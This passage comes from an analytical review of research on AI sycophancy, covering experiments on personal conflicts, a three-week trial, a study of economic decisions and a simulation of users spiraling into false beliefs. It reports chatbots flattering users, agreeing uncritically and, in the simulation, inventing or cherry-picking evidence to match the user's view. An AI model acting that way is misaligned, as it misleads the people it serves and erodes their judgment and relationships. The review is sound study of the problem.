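In study 3, people chatted live with an AI for eight turns about a real conflict from their own past. The researchers accepted only people who remembered something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling off a party list. The researchers chose situations that were fairly minor and in which either side might have a case.

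| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | d | Willingness to repair | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (2a) | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | 1.2 | −1.45 (28%) | 0.9 |
| Label (2b) | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | 0.9 | −1.03 (21%) | 0.6 |
| Live chat (3) | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | 0.6 | −0.49 (10%) | 0.3 |

The table shows the difference between ratings after the agreeing AI and ratings after the critical one. The effect sizes are approximate, calculated from the published margins of error. By the usual standards, the effects are large for imagined dilemmas, but the effect on willingness to repair a real relationship is small.

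People presumably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Someone who has only read four paragraphs about a Christmas dinner has little to weigh the AI's verdict against, while someone who was there has months of memories and grievances.

The messages people wrote give some evidence beyond the ratings. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. The agreeing AI was also much less likely to mention how the other person might see things. This may partly explain the effect, since a user who never hears the sister-in-law's side has less reason to call her. But all of these outcomes come from what participants entered on a form, and nobody checked whether they went on to apologise to anyone.

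### A critical AI as the comparison

In the live chat, the researchers told the agreeing AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other AI to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite. The imagined dilemmas also compared agreement with polite criticism, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

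This makes it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from agreement. Suppose a woman rates herself 5.2 after talking to the agreeing AI and would have rated herself 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If she would have rated herself 4.7 without talking to anyone, agreement and criticism each account for half of the gap. If she would have rated herself 5.2 without talking to anyone, agreement had no effect on her rating and criticism accounts for the whole gap. Sycophancy would still have a downside in that case, because she missed a correction that might have done her good, but it would not have inflated her opinion of herself.

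Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. A group that got no reply at all would have avoided this difficulty.

The three experiments also differed in how deserved the criticism was. In the imagined dilemmas, the criticism matched the Reddit forum's judgment. In the live chat, nobody had judged the conflict beforehand, and the critical AI condemned whatever the user had done. Some of those users were presumably in the right, so agreeing with them was not sycophantic, and the critical AI misled them.

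The choice of comparison matters even more for the evidence on trust. People with more trust in AI change their minds more when it contradicts them, as the conspiracy dialogues showed. Suppose that agreement raises everyone's rating by 0.5 points, while criticism lowers it by 0.3 points among wary people and 0.7 among trusting people. The difference between the agreeable and critical AIs would then be 0.8 points for wary people and 1.2 for trusting people. In an interaction test, trust would appear to amplify "the effect of sycophancy", even though agreement had raised everyone's rating equally.

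### People who like AI

The tone experiment came closest to testing trust. The agreeing reply raised people's sense of being in the right, relative to the critical one, and this effect was larger for people with a more favourable attitude to AI (β = 0.30, q = 0.002). The q-value is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. If β is the change per point on the attitude scale, the effect would differ by about 0.9 points between two people three points apart on that scale, compared with an average effect of about 2 points.

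The published article reports this for one experiment and one outcome. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues state that it did not replicate in the live chat (q = 0.83). That makes it look like a fluke, but the adjustment for multiple tests hides some of the pattern. The researchers tested about twenty traits for each outcome, and the adjustment is correspondingly severe. For someone who cares only about attitudes to AI, the unadjusted results are informative too:

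| Experiment and outcome | Change in effect per point of attitude | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone: feeling in the right | +0.31 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Tone: willingness to repair | −0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0505 |
| Live chat: feeling in the right | not given | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Live chat: willingness to repair | −0.20 | 0.015 | 0.31 |

These figures come from the preprint, which gives 0.31 where the published article gives 0.30. The estimates for willingness to repair are nearly identical in the two experiments, and both suggest a larger effect on people who like AI. One of them missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.0005. Although only one of the four tests met that threshold, their results together are hard to attribute to chance.

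The experiments do not show that people who arrive with a good opinion of AI are more susceptible, because participants gave their opinion of AI after the conversation. For example, two men might both remain convinced that they did nothing wrong, but one thinks better of AI because it agreed with him, while the other thinks worse of it because it condemned him. Reactions like these would link feeling in the right to liking AI in the agreeing group and to disliking AI in the critical group. That would produce an interaction of the kind the researchers found even if earlier opinions of AI had made no difference.

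A person's general attitude toward AI also differs from their trust in its advice. Someone may be excited about what AI will do for medicine without believing that a chatbot gives honest advice about marriage.

### Replies that seem objective

In the label experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective showed a larger effect on feeling in the right (β = 0.72, q < 0.05) and a larger drop in willingness to repair the relationship (β = −0.52, q < 0.01). Cheng and colleagues connect this with a common belief that machines are more neutral than people.

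But participants were rating whoever wrote the reply, which they could hardly do before reading it, so the reply itself probably influenced the rating. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the result could then be. Suppose agreement raises everyone's rating by one point compared with criticism. Half of the participants doubt themselves and give a 3 after criticism or a 4 after agreement. The other half are sure of themselves and give a 5 after criticism or a 6 after agreement. Everyone considers a reply objective if it fits what they already thought, so confident people find agreement objective and self-doubters find criticism objective.

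| | After criticism | After agreement | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who found the reply objective | 3 (self-doubters) | 6 (confident people) | +3 |
| People who found the reply biased | 5 (confident people) | 4 (self-doubters) | −1 |

Perceived objectivity seems to make a very large difference here, although the replies moved everyone by one point. The real result may combine this sorting with amplification, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

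Stanford University reports that participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The rates are also equal in the invented example, at half of each group, even though every person's judgment depends on which reply they got. In the preprint, 7% of people who received agreement and 8% of those who received criticism volunteered in their written comments that the AI was unbiased. More than nine in ten people did not raise the subject, so the equal rates are weak evidence of what most of them noticed.

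A general belief about machines would be better evidence than a rating of one reply. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment on attitudes to a voting reform. Slanted information swayed people more if they believed that machines are neutral, but less if they had more prior trust in AI. Although the experiment tested slanted content rather than agreement with the user, it suggests that this belief and trust in AI may have different effects.

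### The same words from a person or an AI

The label experiment provides the cleanest evidence on trust because participants were randomly assigned to the labels. People who thought a human had written the reply gave it more performance trust (by 0.56 points) and more moral trust (by 1.09 points) than people who thought an AI had. They also rated its quality higher and were more inclined to return for advice. Yet the label did not significantly change the reply's effect on their sense of being right or their willingness to repair the conflict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people's scepticism about the AI did not protect them.

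This counts against the idea that a person must trust an AI for its agreement to affect them. If the effect depended entirely on trust, it should have differed at least somewhat between the two labels, because trust differed by about a point. The words were identical under both labels, so better arguments from one source can't explain the result.

However, the experiment was too small to settle whether the label matters. The published margins of error imply that it could reliably detect only differences between labels of about 0.7 points or more. The whole effect on how right people felt was about 1.5 points, so an AI label that cut it by a third would probably have gone undetected.

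In the conspiracy dialogues, each point of trust changed the AI's influence by about 15% of its average. If trust mattered as much here, one point would change the AI's effect on how right people felt by roughly 0.2 points, far too little to detect in this experiment. The trust scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it means the label result is compatible both with trust making no difference and with trust mattering about as much as it does when an AI contradicts people.

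A label also changes more than trust. Someone may think a human adviser is kinder and more honest but an AI is more impartial, and the effects of these two opinions could cancel out. The participants who saw the AI label were ordinary participants whose trust was somewhat lower on average, so the result does not show what happens to someone who is deeply suspicious of chatbots. The label also did not warn them that the AI might be flattering them. A later section discusses such warnings.

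### Can almost anyone be swayed?

Cheng and colleagues conclude from these results that "almost anyone can be susceptible", not only people who were already vulnerable. The experiments support part of this conclusion. Agreement had a clear average effect in all three, and the participants were not patients or people in crisis, so sycophancy does not affect only a fragile few.

But we can learn little from an average about how the effect varies between people. A mean effect of one point could come from everyone moving by one point, or from half of the people moving by two points and the other half not moving at all. To find out whether a group is immune, researchers have to look at the effect within that group.

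Taken at face value, the attitude results allow a rough estimate for people who dislike AI. In the tone experiment, someone three points less favourable to AI than average would still feel about 1.1 points more in the right after agreement than after criticism, which is a substantial effect. In the live chat, the average effect on willingness to repair the relationship was only about half a point. It shrank by 0.2 for each point less favourable to AI, so it would disappear for someone two and a half points below average. The 0.2 estimate is uncertain and was not significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but it means that the claim about "almost anyone" is better supported for opinions about an imagined quarrel than for plans about a real one.

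Recruitment also limits how widely "anyone" applies. The participants were adults in the United States who were fluent in English and took paid surveys online, with an average age of 38. The experiments can't show whether 14-year-olds, or people in cultures with different ideas about apology, would respond the same way.

The experiments might also understate the effect in ordinary use, since each participant had only one short encounter. Scientific American quotes Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model. A person who consults a chatbot every night about a failing marriage may get more agreement than these participants did.

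### How agreement can build trust

People trusted the agreeing AI more than the critical one. In the tone experiment and the live chat, their performance trust was 6–8% higher and their moral trust 6–9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to use the AI again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy confirmation that they are decent and fair, and cite earlier research in which people judged an algorithm fairer when its decision went their way.

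This could start the loop mentioned in the opening section, in which agreement raises trust and trust raises use. A man whose chatbot tells him he was right in an argument with his brother may ask it next month about an argument with his boss. Companies that train models on users' ratings have an incentive to keep the loop going, because users rated the agreeing AI higher.

The experiments observed only the first step. People rated their intention to return on a seven-point scale, and a 13% higher rating need not mean 13% more visits. The agreeable AI was also compared with a critical one, so the difference in trust may have arisen because people lost trust in the AI that condemned them, without gaining any in the one that agreed. Finding out whether trust keeps rising requires repeated conversations, which is one reason to run a three-week trial like the one in the next section.

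No trait significantly changed the effect of agreement on trust, perceived quality or the wish to return. This null result is more convincing than most because the experiments produced about as many low p-values as chance would. With about twenty traits and four such outcomes, about four unadjusted p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance in each experiment. The preprint lists four in the tone experiment and three in the live chat, and none involves attitudes to AI. Agreement seems to have appealed to people about equally, whether or not they liked AI.

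However, people who liked AI were more willing to return overall. In the live chat, each extra point of favourable attitude was associated with a 0.43-point increase in the wish to return, while agreement added about 0.6 points. In the terms of the opening section, attitude was a predictor of return but not a moderator. If those intentions turn into visits, people who like AI will bear more of the harm because they use it more, even if flattery is no more effective at bringing them back than it is for other people.

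### When praise makes people suspicious

Agreement does not always build trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinion or kept presenting arguments on both sides, and either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone. This comparison is fairer than the Stanford one because the chatbot that did not agree was balanced rather than hostile.

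Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

So agreement made the chatbot seem less genuine when it came with compliments and more genuine when it did not. One participant compared the complimentary version to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because his arguments were good: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

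With about 56 people in each group, neither difference is clear on its own, and the contrast between them is only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Sun and Wang also inferred the effect on trust indirectly, because people who found the chatbot authentic tended to trust it. Agreement had an opposing effect too, since it irritated people less than balance did, and less irritated people were more trusting.

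In the Stanford tone experiment, agreement raised people's moral trust in the AI, including their trust in its honesty, by 0.61 points when the reply sounded neutral. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the reply sounded like a warm friend. Agreement also made people more convinced that they were in the right, and the friendly tone did not noticeably weaken that effect.

Sun and Wang measured attitudes to AI before the conversation but used them only as a control, so their results do not show whether trusting people are slower to suspect flattery. The conversations did not shift opinions about self-driving cars overall. Among people who began with a definite view, 73% kept or strengthened it after neutral agreement and 68% after complimentary agreement, compared with 57% and 60% after hearing both sides. Sun and Wang treat these figures as exploratory. If they hold up, users who watch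 for lavish praise will guard against the more noticeable kind of agreement but miss neutral agreement, which reinforces their views at least as much.

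## Three weeks of agreeable advice: a direct test of prior trust

Between January and April 2026, researchers ran five studies that avoid most of the problems with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The studies had 3,075 participants in total, and the researchers preregistered them by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The largest study lasted three weeks, included a neutral AI for comparison and measured participants' trust in AI advice at the start.

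The trial found no detectably larger effect of sycophancy on people who began with more trust. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether trusting people are more susceptible, but the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference.

### How the trial worked

The 1,364 participants were American adults who matched the country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Everyone with an AI was to have 12 conversations with it, four a week, on topics they picked from a list of 16. In each topic, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could do some harm.

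All three AIs ran on GPT-4o. Language models tend to agree with users even without being told to, so for the neutral AI, the researchers had the model write an ordinary reply and then removed any validating or affirming language in a second step. For the challenging AI, they added a hidden exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. None of the AIs remembered earlier conversations.

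The neutral AI may have seemed cold with every affirming phrase removed, and users may have deserved some of those phrases. Someone who describes a dreadful week and gets no sympathy might think less of the AI for that reason alone. The sycophantic and neutral AIs therefore probably differed in ordinary warmth as well as sycophancy.

### Effects on people's social lives

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI. The difference is equivalent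 to about one person in five answering one point lower.

| Outcome, sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Size of difference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| More inclined towards AI advice, relative to friends and family | 0.33 | 0.034 |
| Less satisfied with social interactions | 0.26 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.09 | 0.26 |
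| Rating oneself above the people one knows | 0.14 | 0.08 |

People who used the sycophantic AI did not feel significantly less understood by others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The trial found little evidence that three weeks of flattery made people conceited, although the last row of the table is consistent with a small effect.

The unchanged social time contrasts with the results of an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Those who gave them up for longer spent more time socialising and felt less lonely, even though 84% of participants said they mostly used AI for productivity. Time spent with others may therefore depend more on how much people use AI than on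 how agreeable it is. If so, heavy users could socialise less even with a perfectly candid chatbot.

The trial also helps show how much of Cheng and colleagues' result came from agreement and how much from criticism, a question they left open. After their conversations, people with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used a neutral AI. This suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured. The question isn't settled, though, because participants in one of the shorter studies (n = 391) credited the sycophantic AI with giving them more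 confidence and clarity than the neutral one (d = 0.39).

### Feeling understood

In the first of the shorter studies, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths from someone close to them much more than from an AI. In the second, the sycophantic AI gave people more of both than the neutral AI did (d = 0.54 and 0.73), while people rated the two AIs about equally for practical advice. In the third, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.27).

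Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, although it kept no memory between sessions. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards AI advice, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because these explanations overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the shift. The researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so other differences may explain these figures.

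If the explanation is right, it suggests why prior trust might matter little. A woman may doubt that a chatbot knows anything about marriage but still feel better after telling it about an argument with her husband. She might then tell it about the next one, even if she thinks it no more competent or honest than before.

### Prior trust made no detectable difference

Prior trust in AI advice did not significantly moderate any of the trial's four primary outcomes. Neither did agreeableness (the personality trait of being cooperative and eager to get along) or the strength of people's social networks. The researchers planned these tests in advance, so they are unlikely to have tested many traits and reported only some. In the shorter study with 391 people, the sycophantic AI received higher ratings of support than the neutral one, and this difference did not depend significantly on how often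 people used AI.

The published null result for trust covers only the four primary outcomes: preference for AI advice, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and self-enhancement (rating oneself above others). On average, sycophancy clearly changed only the preference for AI advice, so the test of trust is most informative there. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory outcome, and the null result does not cover it. Someone could still find that trusting people lost more satisfaction than wary people without contradicting the published results.

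They also reported the null results in a footnote without estimates or margins of error. "Did not moderate" could therefore describe an estimate very close to zero or one that narrowly missed significance. However, the trial's size gives a rough idea of what effects it could have detected.

### How large a difference the trial could have missed

The comparison of the sycophantic and neutral AIs involved about 341 people in each group, or 682 in total. Suppose each person gives one answer, and the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is then

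standard error = 2 ÷ √682 ≈ 0.077

This is the standard error of the average effect of sycophancy. It is also roughly the standard error of the interaction, if the interaction is the change in that effect per standard deviation of trust. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) explains that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the trial would need an interaction of 2.8 × 0.077, or about 0.21.

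That is on a different scale from the average effect of 0.33 on people's preference for AI advice, so it isn't necessarily smaller. The researchers calculated 0.33 by dividing the effect by the variation in people's averages over several weeks. If the standard error on that scale were 0.077, the effect would be more than four standard errors from zero and the p-value would be far below the reported 0.034.

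Working in points on the 7-point scale avoids this problem. The reported p-value is adjusted for multiple comparisons. Depending on how severe that adjustment was, the 0.37-point effect was 2.1 to 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 0.15 to 0.17 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction only if it were at least 0.4 to 0.5 points per standard deviation of trust, which is larger than the average effect. With an interaction that large, sycophancy would have no effect on people one standard deviation below average in trust, or would even put them off AI advice slightly, and would have more than twice the average effect on people one standard deviation above.

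The same figures give the trial's chance of detecting various patterns. In each of these invented cases, the average effect is 0.37 points and trust follows a bell curve:

| How the effect depends on prior trust | Chance of a significant interaction |
|---|---|
| As strongly as in the conspiracy dialogues | 8–9% |
| Rises steadily, from zero at one standard deviation below average | 56–72% |
| Affects only the more trusting half of people | 39–52% |
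| Affects only the most trusting quarter | 77–90% |

In the conspiracy dialogues, the AI's influence changed by about 24% of its average for each standard deviation of trust. If trust mattered that much here, the trial would probably have missed it, because detecting an interaction of that size with 80% power would take roughly 15,000 to 21,000 people in the two groups.

The trial is thus fairly good evidence against the idea that sycophancy draws only a small, very trusting minority towards AI advice. It is weaker evidence against the idea that sycophancy affects only the more trusting half, and it gives almost no evidence on whether trusting people are moderately more susceptible than others. The results for agreeableness and social networks have the same limits.

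These calculations probably slightly overstate the trial's ability to detect an interaction. About 16% of people with an AI did not complete all 12 sessions, and a short questionnaire measures trust imprecisely, which tends to make interactions look smaller than they are. Repeated conversations may also change how people see AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. People's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it tailored its replies. If three weeks of conversations changed people's trust, their initial answers would describe that trust less accurately as the trial went on.

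### Which AI people choose

In everyday life, people choose which AI to talk to and how often to go back to it. In the last of the five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. The AIs were labelled only A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance.

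People who chose the agreeable AI were more likely than others to say they made their choice because the AI understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call their choice objective. So the people who end up with the most agreeable systems may not be the ones who most believe in AI's accuracy, and a survey asking whether people trust AI could miss many of them. The result also casts doubt on the idea, discussed in a later section, that people will avoid sycophancy if companies let them pick a chatbot's personality.

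Many people may get an agreeable AI without choosing one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an unmodified version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In an automated test that repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers, the unmodified version was accurate 59.6% of the time and the objective version 81.9%. But people who discussed policy or drafted emails with the AI rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the unmodified one. Participants rated the unmodified version about as highly as the sycophantic ones, though the study had only about 50 people per version in each task and could have missed a modest difference.

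Trust could still increase the total harm by making people use AI more. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs as Oracles* that people increasingly treated AI as an authority on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. They attributed this partly to how people perceive AI and partly to how the models behave.

The three-week trial is also a limited guide to ordinary use, because people normally choose which AI they talk to. The researchers assigned the sycophantic AI at random, so some participants used a chatbot they would otherwise have quickly abandoned, while others would have chosen it and perhaps used it often. The choice study did not follow people afterward, so we don't know whether those who prefer a sycophantic AI are also affected most by it. If they are, the trial's averages understate the harm to the people who use such systems.

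## Thirty economic decisions: experience with AI and the expectation of flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether flattery changed what people decided, which the three-week trial did not. Their experiment covered about 1,500 American adults, 30 kinds of decision and some 10,000 conversations. They compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one and with no chatbot, a condition the Stanford experiments on personal conflicts lacked. They did not measure prior trust, but they asked how often people used AI and proposed a theory of when trusting a flatterer does harm.

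### Deciding with and without a chatbot

The researchers took their tasks from an existing collection, so they could not pick ones that suited a hypothesis. People decided, for example, how to divide $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and how much tax an imaginary person owed. In 24 of the tasks, the choice could affect real payments. Each person did ten tasks.

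People read about a task and said which of two options they were leaning toward. They then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes talking to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. A ready-made opening message stated their leaning, and most people sent it unedited. The researchers designed the ordinary version of the chatbot to resemble ChatGPT and instructed the more sycophantic version to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

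In one task, people chose how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, up to 20. One participant leaned towards doing more and talked to the ordinary chatbot, which agreed that this would raise earnings but warned that the jobs might feel longer than expected. The participant settled on 10. Another participant leaned towards doing fewer and talked to the more sycophantic version, which called the plan sensible, added that tedious work drains people quickly, and gave no reason to do more. That participant chose 4.

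### Choices moved closer together

For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. The gap should widen if flattery pushes people further the way they already leaned, and narrow if the conversation makes them reconsider. The researchers call this narrowing convergence. They measured the gap in standard deviations so that they could combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages.

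| | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap in choices | Gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's leaning, raising 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet choices converged by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, although most were too imprecise to be conclusive on their own.

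Most experts did not expect this result. The researchers surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related subjects, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have encouraged that prediction.

Convergence isn't always an improvement. Someone who hates risk should keep more in savings than someone who enjoys it, and a chatbot that moves both towards the middle may help neither. The best evidence of a benefit is that the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax calculation. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but flattery could also cause that.

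The more sycophantic version removed nearly all of the convergence, leaving choices about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. The extra flattery therefore affected people's choices but did not push them to extremes. It did widen the gap in how sure people were that the right choice lay on one side of a threshold rather than the other, by 0.12 standard deviations (last column of the table).

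The chatbot's arguments seem to have mattered more than its compliments. Convergence was weaker where a larger share of the arguments supported the user, and this share predicted convergence better than ratings of how flattering the chatbot was. These correlations may not be causal, because people's own messages influenced which arguments came up.

The ordinary version was also fairly typical of chatbots on the market. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary version, and none was as slanted as the more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, whereas people in the last study of the previous section preferred a sycophantic AI to neutral and challenging ones.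 The two results are compatible if people like roughly as much flattery as ordinary chatbots give.

### Frequent users gained more

If heavy users were the most easily flattered, they should have converged least. The reverse happened with the ordinary chatbot. The gap in choices narrowed much more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often (p = 0.02):

| | People | Narrowing with the ordinary chatbot | Narrowing with the more sycophantic chatbot |
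|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly | 1,029 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Use AI less often | 481 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

This split is best read as exploratory. The researchers also split people by whether they used AI for personal advice and by whether they used it for work, and neither split showed a clear difference with the ordinary chatbot.

Frequency of use also doesn't measure trust, since people can use chatbots they doubt. Weekly users rated the conversations in the experiment as considerably more useful and enjoyable, so they probably had a better opinion of AI on average. But they also knew more about how chatbots behave, and splitting participants by frequency of use can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of their opinion.

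If the result holds up, it complicates the calculation of total burden. Frequent users have more conversations that can go wrong, but on decisions like these they may also benefit more from each one.

### A theory of expected flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, much as a shopper allows for a salesman's enthusiasm. In their mathematical model, the AI has useful but imperfect information about the best choice, and it shifts its advice in the direction the user favours. The user subtracts the shift he or she expects and gives some weight to what is left. A simplified form of the model is:

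distortion = weight given to the AI × (actual slant − expected slant)

Suppose a man is selling a bicycle that he thinks is worth a lot, and to please him the chatbot names a price $10 above its honest estimate. He gives its advice a weight of 0.5, so he moves his own estimate halfway towards it. If he expects the extra $10, he subtracts it and the flattery doesn't mislead him. If he expects only $2, the flattery misleads him by 0.5 × (10 − 2) = $4.

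Giving the AI a lot of weight therefore does harm only when the user misjudges how much it flatters. The weight is close to performance trust. The expected flattery concerns moral trust, since someone who expects flattery doubts that the AI is being honest with them. The safest user in this model is someone who thinks the chatbot knows a great deal and correctly judges how much it flatters, rather than a sceptic who ignores it.

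By the same formula, if the seller expects $10 of flattery from a candid chatbot, he will ask $5 too little.

In the full model, advice based on the same information draws together two people who lean opposite ways, while slant they don't expect pushes them apart. For example, one person leans towards putting $700 of $1,000 into a stock fund and the other $300. The chatbot's best estimate is $500 for both, but it shifts its advice by $100 to please each person, recommending $600 to the first and $400 to the second. Each person gives equal weight to their own view and the chatbot's. If both expect the slant, they infer the $500 estimate and end up at $600 and $400. If neither expects it, they end up at $650 and $350.

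The gap shrinks in both cases, from $400 to either $200 or $300. Unsuspecting users would move further apart only if the slant exceeded $200. So the convergence in the experiment does not by itself show that people discounted the flattery, because it could also have happened if they took the chatbot at face value and its information outweighed its slant.

Conlon and Schwardmann cite the difference between frequent and infrequent users as support for the model, because experienced users should know better how much flattery to expect. The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit this explanation less well. If the two groups gave the AI the same weight and differed only in the slant they expected, the difference between them should have been about the same with both chatbots. It was 0.16 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and practically zero with the more sycophantic one.

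A simpler explanation is that frequent users give the AI more weight. They would then gain more from its information and lose more when it becomes more slanted, and both happened. Moving from the ordinary to the more sycophantic version reduced convergence by 0.23 standard deviations for frequent users and 0.06 for infrequent users. On this reading, the experienced users trusted the chatbot more, and their trust helped them as long as it was only moderately sycophantic.

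The results are more consistent with the original theory when participants are split by whether they used AI for personal advice. Among those who did, even the more sycophantic version narrowed the gap, by 0.11 standard deviations. Among the rest, it widened the gap by 0.07, which could be chance, but the difference between the two groups was fairly clear (p = 0.01). Perhaps people who ask chatbots personal questions are the most familiar with their flattery. Settling this would require an experiment that asks people beforehand how much flattery they expect.

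### Ideal reasoners who still go wrong

A theory in which informed users see through flattery seems to conflict with *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The paper's simulated users followed the laws of probability perfectly when revising their beliefs, but some still became almost certain of something false.

A simulated user considers a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure of either answer. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each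 at every level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

Naive users, who assume that every reply is impartial, fared worst. Each report multiplies their odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, so they become more than 99% confident in the false answer once they have heard 12 more reports for it than for the true one. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic, because its replies reinforced whichever opinion the user happened to voice first.

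Informed users know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often as they go. They went wrong far less often than naive users, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates the risk fell again because the flattery became obvious. Requiring the chatbot to report only true evidence helped naive users, but informed users did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that told the truth than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths give a suspicious user fewer signs of sycophancy to notice.

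The two theories reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things:

- **What the user knows.** In the economists' model, the user knows the average slant and its direction, and can subtract it. The informed user in the simulation starts with no idea whether the chatbot flatters never, always or somewhere in between.
- **How long they talk.** The economists model a single message. In the simulation, each reply changes what the user says next, which changes the following reply.
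- **What flattery does to information.** A slanted message in the economists' model still contains the AI's honest estimate plus a bit extra. A sycophantic reply in the simulation may contain no honest information at all, so there is nothing to recover by subtracting.
- **What counts as harm.** The economists ask whether people are misled on average. Chandra and colleagues count extreme cases, which can become more common while the average user learns the truth.

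The last point matters most for who is harmed. In one of the simulations, half of the replies were sycophantic, and informed users correctly expected half on average, but some of them still ended up nearly certain of a falsehood. Knowing how often chatbots flatter does not tell a user which replies are flattery.

Three-minute conversations were almost certainly too short to reveal such spirals. A naive simulated user who hears five supporting replies in a row goes from 50% confidence to about 88%, well short of 99%. But the simulated users hear only from the chatbot, while most real people also have friends, newspapers and doctors. The simulation shows that careful reasoning is not a complete defence, but it doesn't measure how often real people spiral. The next section covers heavy users, who have long conversations more often.

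### When the AI chooses the evidence

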